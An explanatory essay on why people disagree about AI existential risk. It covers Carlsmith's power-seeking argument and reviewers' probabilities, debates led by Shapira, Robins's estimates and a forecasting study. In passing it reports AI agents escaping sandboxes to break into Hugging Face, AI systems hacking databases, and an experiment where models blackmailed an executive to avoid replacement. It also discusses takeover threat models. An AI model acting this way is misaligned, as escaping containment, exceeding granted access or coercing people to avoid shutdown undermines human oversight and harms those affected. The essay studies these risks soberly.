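The question of whether AI could take over comes before the question of whether it would want to, because an AI's chance of success affects whether it has a reason to try. The questions describe what the AI can do, rather than calling it "superintelligent", so that both people picture roughly the same thing. It also helps to ask the third and fourth questions again about the weaker AI described in the first question.

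People find it hard to keep granting a premise they think is false. Shapira tried a similar approach with Vardi, separating whether AI could take over from whether it would choose to. When Shapira asked whether it could, Vardi first said that large corporations are already superintelligent and that he worries about them instead. Asked again, he said AI lacks desires. Shapira then set desire aside by supposing that a hacker orders the data centre to kill all humans. Vardi replied that people had controlled the risk from nuclear weapons with treaties and safeguards. Shapira asked whether he meant that the attack would probably fail. Vardi said no, he meant that people would not necessarily build such a data centre, and would start to build protections.

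Shapira asked him to suppose that somebody did build it and that it obeyed any command. Vardi objected that this was now "a very conditional probability" and never gave an answer. Each added condition does make the scenario less likely, but Shapira wanted to know which step Vardi's estimate of a less than 1% chance of extinction by 2050 depended on, not how likely the scenario was. Vardi never said that AI would lose. From what he did say, his estimate seems to depend largely on people refusing to build a dangerous system without protections, and on AI having no wish to harm us.

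In this invented conversation, Petra tries the questions on her brother Oskar, who has just told her that AI won't take over because software doesn't want anything.

She asks Oskar whether AI will do every computer job by 2050, and he says it probably will, putting the chance at 70%. She then asks whether it will go far beyond the best people. He thinks the chance of that is only 10%, even if AI can do the jobs, because research needs experiments and experiments are slow.

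"Suppose it happens anyway," says Petra. "There are millions of copies, and a lot of them try to take control. Do they win?"

"They wouldn't try. It's software."

"We'll come to that. In this question they're trying."

Oskar thinks about it. "Then they win, four times out of five. But nobody would let millions of them run unsupervised."

"Maybe not, so I'll write that down under what gets built. Now suppose they're running and they could win. Do they try?"

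"I was thinking of the thing that writes my emails," he says. "If it could run a country, I don't know. One in three?"

"And if they won?"

"That would be terrible, obviously."

Multiplying Oskar's answers (70% × 10% × 80% × one third) gives just under 2%. His original objection, that software doesn't want anything, reduces the danger only by a factor of three. His doubt that AI will go far beyond people reduces it by a factor of ten, and he hadn't mentioned it until Petra asked. Raising that answer to 70% would bring his total to about 13%. Petra still has to ask about the weaker AI and about supervision, which his numbers may not include. She should also ask him again in a week, because he may have invented the "one in three" on the spot.

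### LeCun's combined position

LeCun's published objections express all three doubts. On building powerful AI, he predicted in 2024 that reaching human level would take "at least a decade and probably much more" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Brown University (2026) reports that he sees the language-model approach as essentially a dead end.

He argued against takeover on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that good AIs would police rogue ones, that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks spam, and that breakthroughs spread too fast for anyone to get far ahead. He had argued in 2019 that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent.

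On values, he said in 2024 that a desire to dominate has to be hardwired and that people will build AI to be submissive. He said developers would correct the AI's guardrails whenever it did something unexpected, much as engineers spent decades making jet engines reliable.

He may therefore, like Dan, have separate reasons that would each be enough to keep him calm. *Why They Disagree* maps part of his 2024 case as three separate arguments for the same conclusion, that AI's catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. It also warns that the reasoning people express may not be what produced their opinion.

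But LeCun's reasons mostly assume that AI will improve gradually, with many developers at a similar level. Good AIs can police a rogue one only if they are about as capable as it is, and developers can correct their mistakes only if the early ones are survivable. He says the first false assumption "doomers" make is that superintelligence will arrive as a sudden event.

LeCun's reasons all assume gradual progress, which greatly affects how confident he can be. If three independent reasons each had a 10% chance of being wrong, there would be only a 0.1% chance that all three were wrong. But if sudden progress would make all three wrong, and it had a 5% chance of happening, the chance that all three were wrong would be at least 5%. So gradual progress is a good candidate for LeCun's crux, though he hasn't said that sudden progress would change his mind.

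His admirers and critics sometimes think he claims more than he does. He doesn't say that human-level AI is impossible or that language models are safe by design. In 2024 he agreed with people who call language models uncontrollable, and contrasted them with the "objective-driven" systems he favours, whose objectives could include guardrails. His argument about AI values is therefore mainly about systems that developers haven't built yet.

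It would be interesting to ask him whether he would worry if language models reached human level after all. He might say yes, or he might say that by "not controllable" he meant only that nobody can guarantee what they write, which is very different from saying that they would seek power.

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun calls effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, "super toxic" and says its followers in AI companies suffer from paranoia. Someone who believes AI is dangerous could reply that LeCun has his own AI company to promote. Neither remark helps anyone work out whether AI will kill us.

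### When a new objection is an evasion

Richard Hanania, who runs a think tank and writes a popular newsletter, has even more objections than LeCun. Shapira goes through them in *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*. They include the claims that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns, that alignment will be fairly easy, that AI will seek power only if someone programs it to, that it will negotiate with people, and that rival AIs will keep each other in check.

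Hanania writes that he found the arguments for doom somewhat compelling but had always felt instinctively that they were wrong. He adds that this could be motivated reasoning, because he hated the thought of giving up his usual subjects for a narrow technical issue. His instinct apparently came before his list of objections, though several of them could still be right.

A doubter who responds to a rebuttal with a new objection may, like Dan, still have a good reason left, even if the believer feels that he is dodging. People also don't usually give all their reasons at once. In *Why They Disagree*, speakers gave more than one line of argument for only 118 of 1,943 conclusions. Someone who mentions a second reason only when the first is challenged may have held it all along.

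How she treats the first objection is more revealing. If she admits that it failed and becomes a little less confident, she is behaving like Eve, the invented sceptic whose estimate rose each time one of her reasons failed. If four objections fail and she is still just as sure, or if she raises the first one again next week as if nobody had answered it, that looks much more like evasion. Even then, she may have one excellent reason that was always enough by itself, but she should be able to say what it is.

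Objections that contradict each other can still be honest if each one covers a different possibility. Freud tells a joke about a man accused of damaging a kettle he had borrowed. The man says that he returned it undamaged, that it already had a hole when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed it. He knows what happened, so he can't honestly say all three. A sceptic might say both that AI will be too stupid to threaten us and that it will be wise enough to be kind, because she doesn't know how clever it will become and is offering one reason for each possibility. She still needs a reason to be calm about AI that is clever enough to take over but not wise enough to be kind.

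People who believe in AI catastrophe also change position. *varieties of doom* accuses them of a "seven way motte-and-bailey", which means defending an ambitious claim until someone attacks it, retreating to an easier one, and later returning to the ambitious claim. It says that people who stop believing in one kind of doom transfer their anxiety to another. For example, a man might say that AI will kill everyone and, when challenged, say he only meant that people would lose influence over their governments. Losing influence could still be a disaster. But if he can no longer defend his estimate of the chance of extinction, he should lower it and not go back to the old number later.

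Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for critics to answer. That is frustrating for critics, but it doesn't show that anyone is evading them, because people in the community have different worries. If Anna fears misaligned goals and Boris fears gradual loss of control, Boris isn't changing his story when he raises his own worry after a critic has refuted Anna.

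Public commitments can mislead as well. Vardi signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, though he thinks extinction by 2050 is very unlikely. He told Shapira that he signed because he wants society to have more control over the technology. A believer who cites his signature as evidence that AI may kill everyone has misunderstood why he signed.

### Reading the Hugging Face hack

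When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people with each of these doubts had to interpret the incident. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about it. He said the agents did exactly what their makers had asked, and escaped because their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents totally preventable. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

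Someone who doubts that powerful AI will be built can argue that a computer can quickly check whether a hacking attempt worked, so AI's success at hacking is weak evidence about its judgement in other kinds of work. That is reasonable unless she used to say that AI could never carry out a complicated operation without people guiding it. If she did, she has lost one of her reasons for doubt and should say so.

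Someone who doubts takeover can still say that hacking one website is far from taking over the world. But if he expects people to contain a hostile AI, he should be troubled that a leading company failed to contain agents that weren't even trying to take over. Because they weren't trying to, the hack wasn't a "warning shot" as titotal uses the term in *The bullseye framework*, though people may still learn from it.

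The objection about values is harder to apply because much depends on what "asked" means. If LeCun is right, the agents had no rebellious wishes, which fits his view that AI won't want to dominate anyone. But Russell's coffee robot had none either, and it was still dangerous. If the two sides avoid the word "asked", they may agree that the agents pursued a goal their makers gave them but used means their makers hadn't approved. They would then disagree about whether developers can reliably rule out such means in stronger systems.

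Critics who call extinction a distraction from present harms can treat the hack as a present harm and demand better security and legal liability. Many believers in extinction risk want the same things, so the two groups could support the same law while still disagreeing about extinction.

LeCun's explanation also gives a reason to question his earlier confidence that nobody would be stupid enough to leave safeguards out of a superintelligent machine's objective. By his own account, a leading company has now built safeguards of another kind badly. He can answer that OpenAI's agents are far from superintelligent, and that engineers learn from such failures, as they did with jet engines. According to Forlini, an OpenAI safety researcher agrees that AI companies understand security poorly, but considers this one of the main reasons AI may do "great harm to the world". The researcher and LeCun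 seem to see the same problem but differ about whether companies will fix it in time.

Later incidents could help settle whether LeCun is right to blame bad design. If the escapes stop after companies rebuild their sandboxes, even as agents become more capable, his explanation will look right. If stronger agents keep escaping from sandboxes that independent security experts had judged sound, it will be much harder to blame bad design.

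## Locating a disagreement with numbers

Petra located Oskar's main doubt by asking him for a number at each step. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked himself similar questions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and Open Philanthropy then put them to other people. The paper considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware".

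His argument has six premises. Each assumes that the earlier ones are true, and he gave each a probability:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
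5. This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The note has no new numbers for the premises, so readers can't tell from it which premises he had changed his mind about.

He gives the difficulty of alignment only 40% partly because developers just need an AI that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. He expects it to be very hard to build one that would never seek power, whatever the situation. A dangerous system also has to look good enough for somebody to use it, and he thinks ordinary testing would expose many problems unless the AI deceived its makers. He gives disempowerment only 40% because a world that had suffered $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane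 Katrina, might still prevent it.

### Reviewers who ended far apart

Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects twelve reviews that Open Philanthropy requested, along with the reviewers' probabilities. The reviewers included the philosophers David Thorstad and David Wallace; Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance; Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*; and Kokotajlo and Lifland, who now forecast very fast progress in AI.

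| | APS systems feasible | Strong incentives | Alignment much harder | $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
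| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner reach almost the same total for different reasons. Both expect APS systems later than Carlsmith does, but Aschenbrenner gives the same 40% as Carlsmith for alignment. His total is lower than Carlsmith's partly because he expects people to correct misaligned systems fairly easily. He also thinks any they failed to correct would probably have only slightly wrong values, which might be better than ours. Garfinkel disagrees with Carlsmith most about alignment, because he thinks selecting AI that doesn't seek power may be easy in practice. If experiments showed that training can't remove power-seeking, Garfinkel would have more reason than Aschenbrenner to change his total.

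Wallace resembles Ada, the invented sceptic who doubts that anyone will build powerful AI. His 2% is lower than Carlsmith's total only because he gives APS systems a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. If they become feasible, his numbers imply a 17% chance that humanity loses power for good, while Carlsmith's imply 8%.

### Splitting the gap between two people

It is hard to see from a table like this how much each premise contributes to a gap, because the premises multiply. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which you raise ten to get that number, so log 10 is 1, log 100 is 2 and log 4 is about 0.6. Suppose two people's totals are P and Q, and their probabilities for the six premises are p₁ to p₆ and q₁ to q₆. Then:

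log(P/Q) = log(p₁/q₁) + log(p₂/q₂) + … + log(p₆/q₆)

Each term on the right is the part of the gap due to one premise. A term is zero if the two people agree about that premise, and negative if the person with the lower total gave that premise the higher probability.

The table below applies the formula to Carlsmith and two reviewers, with the higher total on top in each ratio. The percentages are shares of the whole gap.

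| Premise | Carlsmith ÷ Thorstad | Logarithm | Kokotajlo ÷ Carlsmith | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 0.87 | −0.06 (−1%) | 1.18 | 0.07 (8%) |
| Strong incentives | 4 | 0.60 (11%) | 1.13 | 0.05 (6%) |
| Alignment much harder | 400 | 2.60 (48%) | 1.88 | 0.27 (29%) |
| $1 trillion of damage | 2.17 | 0.34 (6%) | 1.38 | 0.14 (15%) |
| Disempowerment | 80 | 1.90 (35%) | 2.38 | 0.38 (40%) |
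| Catastrophe | 0.97 | −0.01 (0%) | 1.03 | 0.01 (1%) |
| Product of all six | 233,000 | 5.37 | 8.5 | 0.93 |

Thorstad's total is about one in 4.5 million. Nearly half of the gap between him and Carlsmith comes from the difficulty of alignment, and about a third from disempowerment. None of it comes from doubt that APS systems will be feasible, which Thorstad thought more likely than Carlsmith did. Faster progress in AI would therefore do little to settle their disagreement. Thorstad still doubts that AI will seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one.

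The largest part of the gap between Carlsmith's and Kokotajlo's estimates comes from disempowerment. Carlsmith gives people a 60% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment after AI has done $1 trillion of damage, and Kokotajlo gives them 5%. Kokotajlo doubted that civilisation would respond well, and saw many ways people might never get a useful warning. How governments and companies react to incidents such as the Hugging Face hack is some evidence of how well civilisation would respond, though those incidents are far smaller.

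Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65%. Reviewers didn't have to get their totals by multiplying, and he worried that multiplying many steps gives too low an answer. About a sixth of the gap between his 65% and Carlsmith's total therefore doesn't come from the numbers they gave for the premises.

The premise that contributes most to the gap between two estimates need not be a crux. If Carlsmith persuaded Thorstad to accept his number for alignment alone, Thorstad's total would rise 400-fold but still be only about one in 11,000. If Thorstad also accepted Carlsmith's number for disempowerment, the total would reach 0.7%. Like the invented Dan, Thorstad has two doubts, and either would be enough to keep him from worrying.

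Logarithms also measure ratios, which aren't always what matters. On a log scale, Thorstad is almost six times as far from Carlsmith as Kokotajlo is. But a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe should care more about percentage points, and the premises imply that Kokotajlo is 38 points from Carlsmith while Thorstad is only five.

### Whether many steps make the total too low

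In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump even odds at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%. Trump won, and Yudkowsky uses the forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability.

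Carlsmith acknowledges several ways this can happen, one of which is that people may not really imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose Nadia thinks two kinds of world are equally likely. In the bad kind, developers are careless and governments are slow, so each of the premises about alignment, $1 trillion of damage and disempowerment has a 90% chance of being true. In the good kind, each has a 10% chance. Asked about each premise separately, she would say 50%, and multiplying those answers gives 12.5%, but the right answer is 36.5%, the average of 72.9% (90% cubed) and 0.1% (10% cubed). Once the premises about alignment and damage have come true, she should be almost certain that she is in the bad kind of world, and give disempowerment an 89% chance instead of 50%.

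People may also avoid very high numbers. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80% can't get a total above about 26% from six premises, or 11% from ten. A catastrophe might also happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, a scientist might build an APS system out of curiosity, even if there were no strong incentive to build one. Carlsmith accepts this, so he treats his total as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

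In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares called the report clear and well-reasoned, but he put the risk at more than 77%. He used three premises instead of six, and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. He thought the argument should treat survival, not catastrophe, as the outcome that requires many things to happen. This choice makes a large difference for anyone who gives each step a moderate probability. If there are five steps, each with an 80% chance, humanity has a 33% chance of surviving if survival requires all five, but a 67% chance if catastrophe requires all five.

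Carlsmith replies that a short argument can hide necessary steps, and that some events require many things to happen. He checked his answer by condensing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again. This isn't very reassuring, because he was trying to keep his numbers consistent and, as he admits, was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

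A better reply is that having six steps doesn't force anyone to a low total. Reviewers who answered Carlsmith's six questions reached totals from 0.00002% to 65%. Lifland reached 30% because he gave no premise less than 65%. Comparing two people who answer the same questions may also cancel some of the bias, if both are equally prone to it.

But the bias may be stronger in sceptics, who have to imagine things they find incredible. Thorstad's probabilities for the first four premises multiply to about one in 22,000. He gives disempowerment only a 0.5% chance even if all four are true, though in that case he would already have been badly wrong about AI's goals. He may have allowed for that, but it would be worth asking him what else he would then reconsider.

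### False precision and ignorance

Carlsmith wants readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". His total varied from about 1% to 10% with his mood, and from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high estimates for the premises. The reviewers' numbers may be no steadier. Their instructions, in Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), allowed short answers. Some reviewers may also have read the premises differently. The published table marks one computer scientist's answer of far below 0.1% as a possible misinterpretation.

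Because of these problems, the logarithms don't reliably show which premise Thorstad and Carlsmith disagree about more, though they do show a disagreement about both. If Thorstad had given alignment 1% instead of 0.1%, the largest share of the gap would have come from disempowerment, and few people can tell whether their confidence in a claim is 0.1% or 1%. Carlsmith defends using numbers at all on the grounds that words such as "significant risk" would make the disagreement even harder to find.

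In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) objects that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. If you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one side in six has a star. Lohn calls this 1/6 the Belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it. As many as four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you assume the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3.

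Lohn suggests that experts divide their confidence between certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability then depends only on the two certainties:

probability = certainty it will ÷ (certainty it will + certainty it won't)

Suppose a sceptic is 0.05% certain of catastrophe and 49.95% certain there won't be one, and puts the other 50% down to ignorance, which gives her a 0.1% probability of catastrophe. A worried colleague is also 0.05% certain of catastrophe, but only 0.15% certain there won't be one, and puts the other 99.8% down to ignorance, which gives him a probability of 25%. They see the same amount of evidence for catastrophe, but their probabilities differ 250-fold because the sceptic sees much more evidence against it. Lohn uses these figures to show what could explain a 250-fold gap between two real groups of forecasters. The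 reasons those groups gave, however, suggest that they also saw different amounts of evidence for catastrophe.

Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment raises the same question. Showing that the arguments for power-seeking fail doesn't show that AI won't seek power. To reach 0.1%, Thorstad needs either evidence that it won't or a reason to think that claims like "AI will seek power" are very improbable until someone proves them. Carlsmith could ask him which he is relying on.

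Lohn admits that the method has its own problems. Experts have to guess two numbers instead of one, and they are still trying to quantify something nobody knows. Combining their estimates is also difficult. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they assign the rest to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the combination rule. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

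### The Doom Train

Carlsmith's reviewers had months and a long report to read. Liron Shapira, the podcaster who questioned Vardi about a data centre full of AI geniuses, uses a quicker method. His "Doom Train" has 11 stops, each of them a claim that would give a listener a reason to get off before reaching catastrophe. In June 2025 Liam Robins, a mathematics student, put probabilities on the claims, and he revised them in August 2026. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gives both sets:

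| Claim | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI won't arrive soon | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't become much more intelligent than people | 1% | 1% |
| AI can't threaten people physically | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence makes AI morally good | 30% | 15% |
| Companies develop AI safely, and it improves at a manageable pace (two stops, which Robins combined) | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% | 25% |
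| People can find a way to align superintelligence | 20% | 20% |
| If they do, there will be peace | 80% | 80% |
| A misaligned superintelligence would spare us | 1% | 1% |
| Believing in AI doom is bad reasoning | – | – |

Robins took the combined claim about safety and pace to mean that people would notice a misaligned AI and stop it in time. His answers imply a 37.5% chance of doom in 2025 and 42.2% in 2026.

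His confidence in three of the claims changed. He became more confident that human-level AI will arrive by 2040, because AI agents had improved so much and AI had made breakthroughs in mathematics. He became less hopeful that intelligence brings goodness after AI systems hacked into databases and did other things they admitted were wrong, although he calls this evidence fairly weak. He became more hopeful that people would stop a rogue AI, because recent incidents had served as warnings, and governments and companies were paying attention.

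Either of the first two changes would have raised his 37.5% to about 42% on its own. The third would have lowered it to about 34%.

An experiment had already changed Robins's estimates in June 2025. In Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a debate from that July, Robins says he had given a 40% chance that AI would be aligned by default. He cut this to 15% after reading *Agentic Misalignment*, in which models blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement. His confidence that AI won't try to conquer the universe also fell, from 50% to 25%.

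### What moved Robins most

In 2025 Robins published a total of 3.38%, which he got by multiplying his original answer of 37.5% by three discounts. None of the discounts was about AI itself. He applied 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials didn't seem worried either.

Shapira attacked all three discounts in the debate. He argued that humanity's survival so far is no evidence against doom in 2027, because people in a world that was about to end would also have survived until then. This is a good point about survival, but it applies less well to failed predictions. If the people who predicted worldwide famine in the 1970s had been right, many people would have survived to remember it, so their failure is some evidence about such predictions. To show that officials were worried, Shapira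 read out praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* from people who had worked in national security. Robins weakened his discounts to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which raised his total from 3% to 8%.

By August 2026 he had dropped two of the discounts entirely. He now thought it had been naive to assume that developers and officials would speak up or stop if they saw danger. Many developers had also begun to speak up, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help control the pace of development. He kept some trust in superforecasters by averaging their estimate with his own:

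(60% × 0.88%) + (40% × 42.22%) = 17.42%

Robins admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have given him 9%, and 40% would have given him 26%. He also averages answers to different questions. The superforecasters' 0.88% is their estimate of the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is not quite what he means by doom.

If Robins had kept his original discounts, his new answers about AI would have raised his total only from 3.38% to 3.8%. On a log scale, changing the discounts accounted for about 93% of the rise to 17.42%. So his low estimate in 2025 depended mostly on trusting other people's judgement over his own, and a friend who had argued with him only about AI would have changed it little.

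In the debate, Shapira asked Robins to forget the calculation and give his intuition. Robins said 3%, and accepted that this could look like motivated reasoning. He explained that his intuition was so low because he had already been thinking in terms of the discounts. His estimate did rise when he later stopped believing in them, which partly supports this explanation. But right after raising his total to 8%, he said his gut feeling was still about 5%.

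### What the list leaves out

Robins's most important reason in 2025, that the experts would have noticed the danger, wasn't one of Shapira's stops. The nearest stop was the claim that believing in doom is bad reasoning, but Robins didn't use it to adjust his estimate because he thought predicting the future was as hard for sceptics as for believers. Shapira said in the debate that Robins shouldn't have a separate set of discounts, and that everything should be a stop on the train. That would work only if the list included a stop for Robins's main reason.

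There is also no stop for someone who expects governments to ban superintelligence, or for someone like Hanson, who thinks the future could be good even if AI runs it. A believer who lists objections will tend to include the ones he has heard most often and can answer. A sceptic who lists the steps to catastrophe could leave out the gradual loss of control that worries some believers most.

The list's rule, as Robins describes it, is also misleading because it requires anyone who doesn't believe in doom to agree with at least one of the 11 claims. Suppose someone gives each of ten stops a 10% chance of being right, regardless of whether the earlier ones are. She thinks every claim is probably false, but she sees only a 35% chance that all ten are false, so she can doubt doom without agreeing with any of them. Shapira says that his stops are somewhat ad hoc, that their probabilities don't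 simply multiply, and that a really good version might need 11,000 of them.

Robins told Shapira that he would trust superforecasters less if they turned out to have different reasons for being calm. The invented sceptics Ada, Ben and Cara show why that might make sense. Each of them gives a 1% chance of catastrophe, but for a reason that the other two reject. If you average their probabilities at each step and then multiply the averages, you get about 14%.

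## What studies of the disagreement have found

Robins said he would trust superforecasters less if they turned out to have different reasons for being calm about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had already asked some of them for their reasons in 2023, during two months of debate with people who were worried.

The project grew out of a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated several risks to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI, and didn't have enough time to absorb them in a couple of months spent discussing a dozen other questions as well.

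The follow-up in April and May 2023 covered only AI, partly to test that explanation. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

### Eight weeks of argument

The researchers picked people because they disagreed, so we can't use the study to estimate how common either view is. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the researchers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

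The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on AI before they started. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Between calls, they argued on a private forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on all this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Much of this small change had little to do with the other side's arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

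Another of the six had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover. The study defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people survived or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left billions of people alive and working would not count, so someone could lower her estimate of existential catastrophe without becoming less afraid of losing control to AI.

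At the end, the researchers asked all participants for the best arguments on each side. The concerned participants knew that sceptics thought extinction required too many things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be very hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The sceptics could explain why the concerned participants worried about fast progress, unsolved alignment and companies rushing. One sceptic wrote in the voice of the concerned side, beginning, "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding, the risk-skeptic team has provided no convincing argument".

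This was a weaker test than Caplan's, because nobody had to guess which answers came from impostors. Some participants also still complained that the other group misunderstood them. But the test is good evidence against the idea that sceptics like these would become alarmed if they heard the arguments properly.

### What the groups disagreed about

Both groups thought people would probably build powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Ada, the invented sceptic, gives powerful AI a 2% chance, far below either median.

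The sceptics were more like Marta, who expected AI to reach expert level but not to go far beyond it. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

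The 405-year gap may partly reflect how people read the question. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people followed the advice of AIs that truly represented their interests, or if people gradually turned themselves into machines. Two people who expect the same events could give very different dates if they answer that question differently.

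Participants also disagreed about what AI would want. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. One sceptic compared killing every human to hunting down every last cockroach on Earth, and asked who would go to the trouble. Another thought an AI might be just as happy doing pure mathematics. Concerned participants replied by appealing to instrumental convergence.

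Many sceptics also stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone. To check how much this mattered, the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a 32-fold difference, compared with 250-fold for existential catastrophe at the start of the project. The difficulty of killing everyone therefore accounts for some of the gap, but the groups would still disagree strongly without it. The groups also differed about how well society would respond, with sceptics expecting early accidents to lead to better safeguards.

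Over a longer period the two groups looked more alike. The researchers asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below four out of ten:

| When one of these happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
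| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

One sceptic said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Others thought even a 1% risk this century was high. Many of these sceptics therefore had doubts about timing, which a debate over whether AI is dangerous could easily miss. However, there may be less agreement than the totals suggest, because the list also includes human misuse of AI and nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead.

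### How much one answer would tell you

Lewis objected that careful people rarely have a crux, because no single fact would overturn what they believe. Rosenberg and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring cruxes as a matter of degree. They and the participants suggested about 250 events that might happen by 2030 and turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

Call the existential catastrophe U and the possible crux C. Each participant estimated the chance of C, and the chance of U if C happened. Together with their overall estimate of U, this fixes the chance they should give U if C does not happen. The next step is to measure how uncertain someone is who gives U a probability p:

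H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With base-10 logarithms, H is 0 for someone who is certain and about 0.3 for someone at 50%. The value of information is how much a person expects her uncertainty to fall when she learns whether C happened:

Value of information = H(U now) − [P(C) × H(U if C) + P(not C) × H(U if not C)]

The report's main example is a concerned participant who gives catastrophe a 25% chance and some other event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If that event happens, her 25% will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. Her uncertainty is now 0.2442. It will be 0.1009 if the event happens and 0.2642 if it doesn't, for a weighted average of 0.2315. She therefore expects to lose 0.0127, or about 5% of her uncertainty. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens would remove all of it.

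About half of the concerned participants had at least one question this informative, compared with 9.5% of sceptics. But someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance has very little uncertainty for a question to reduce.

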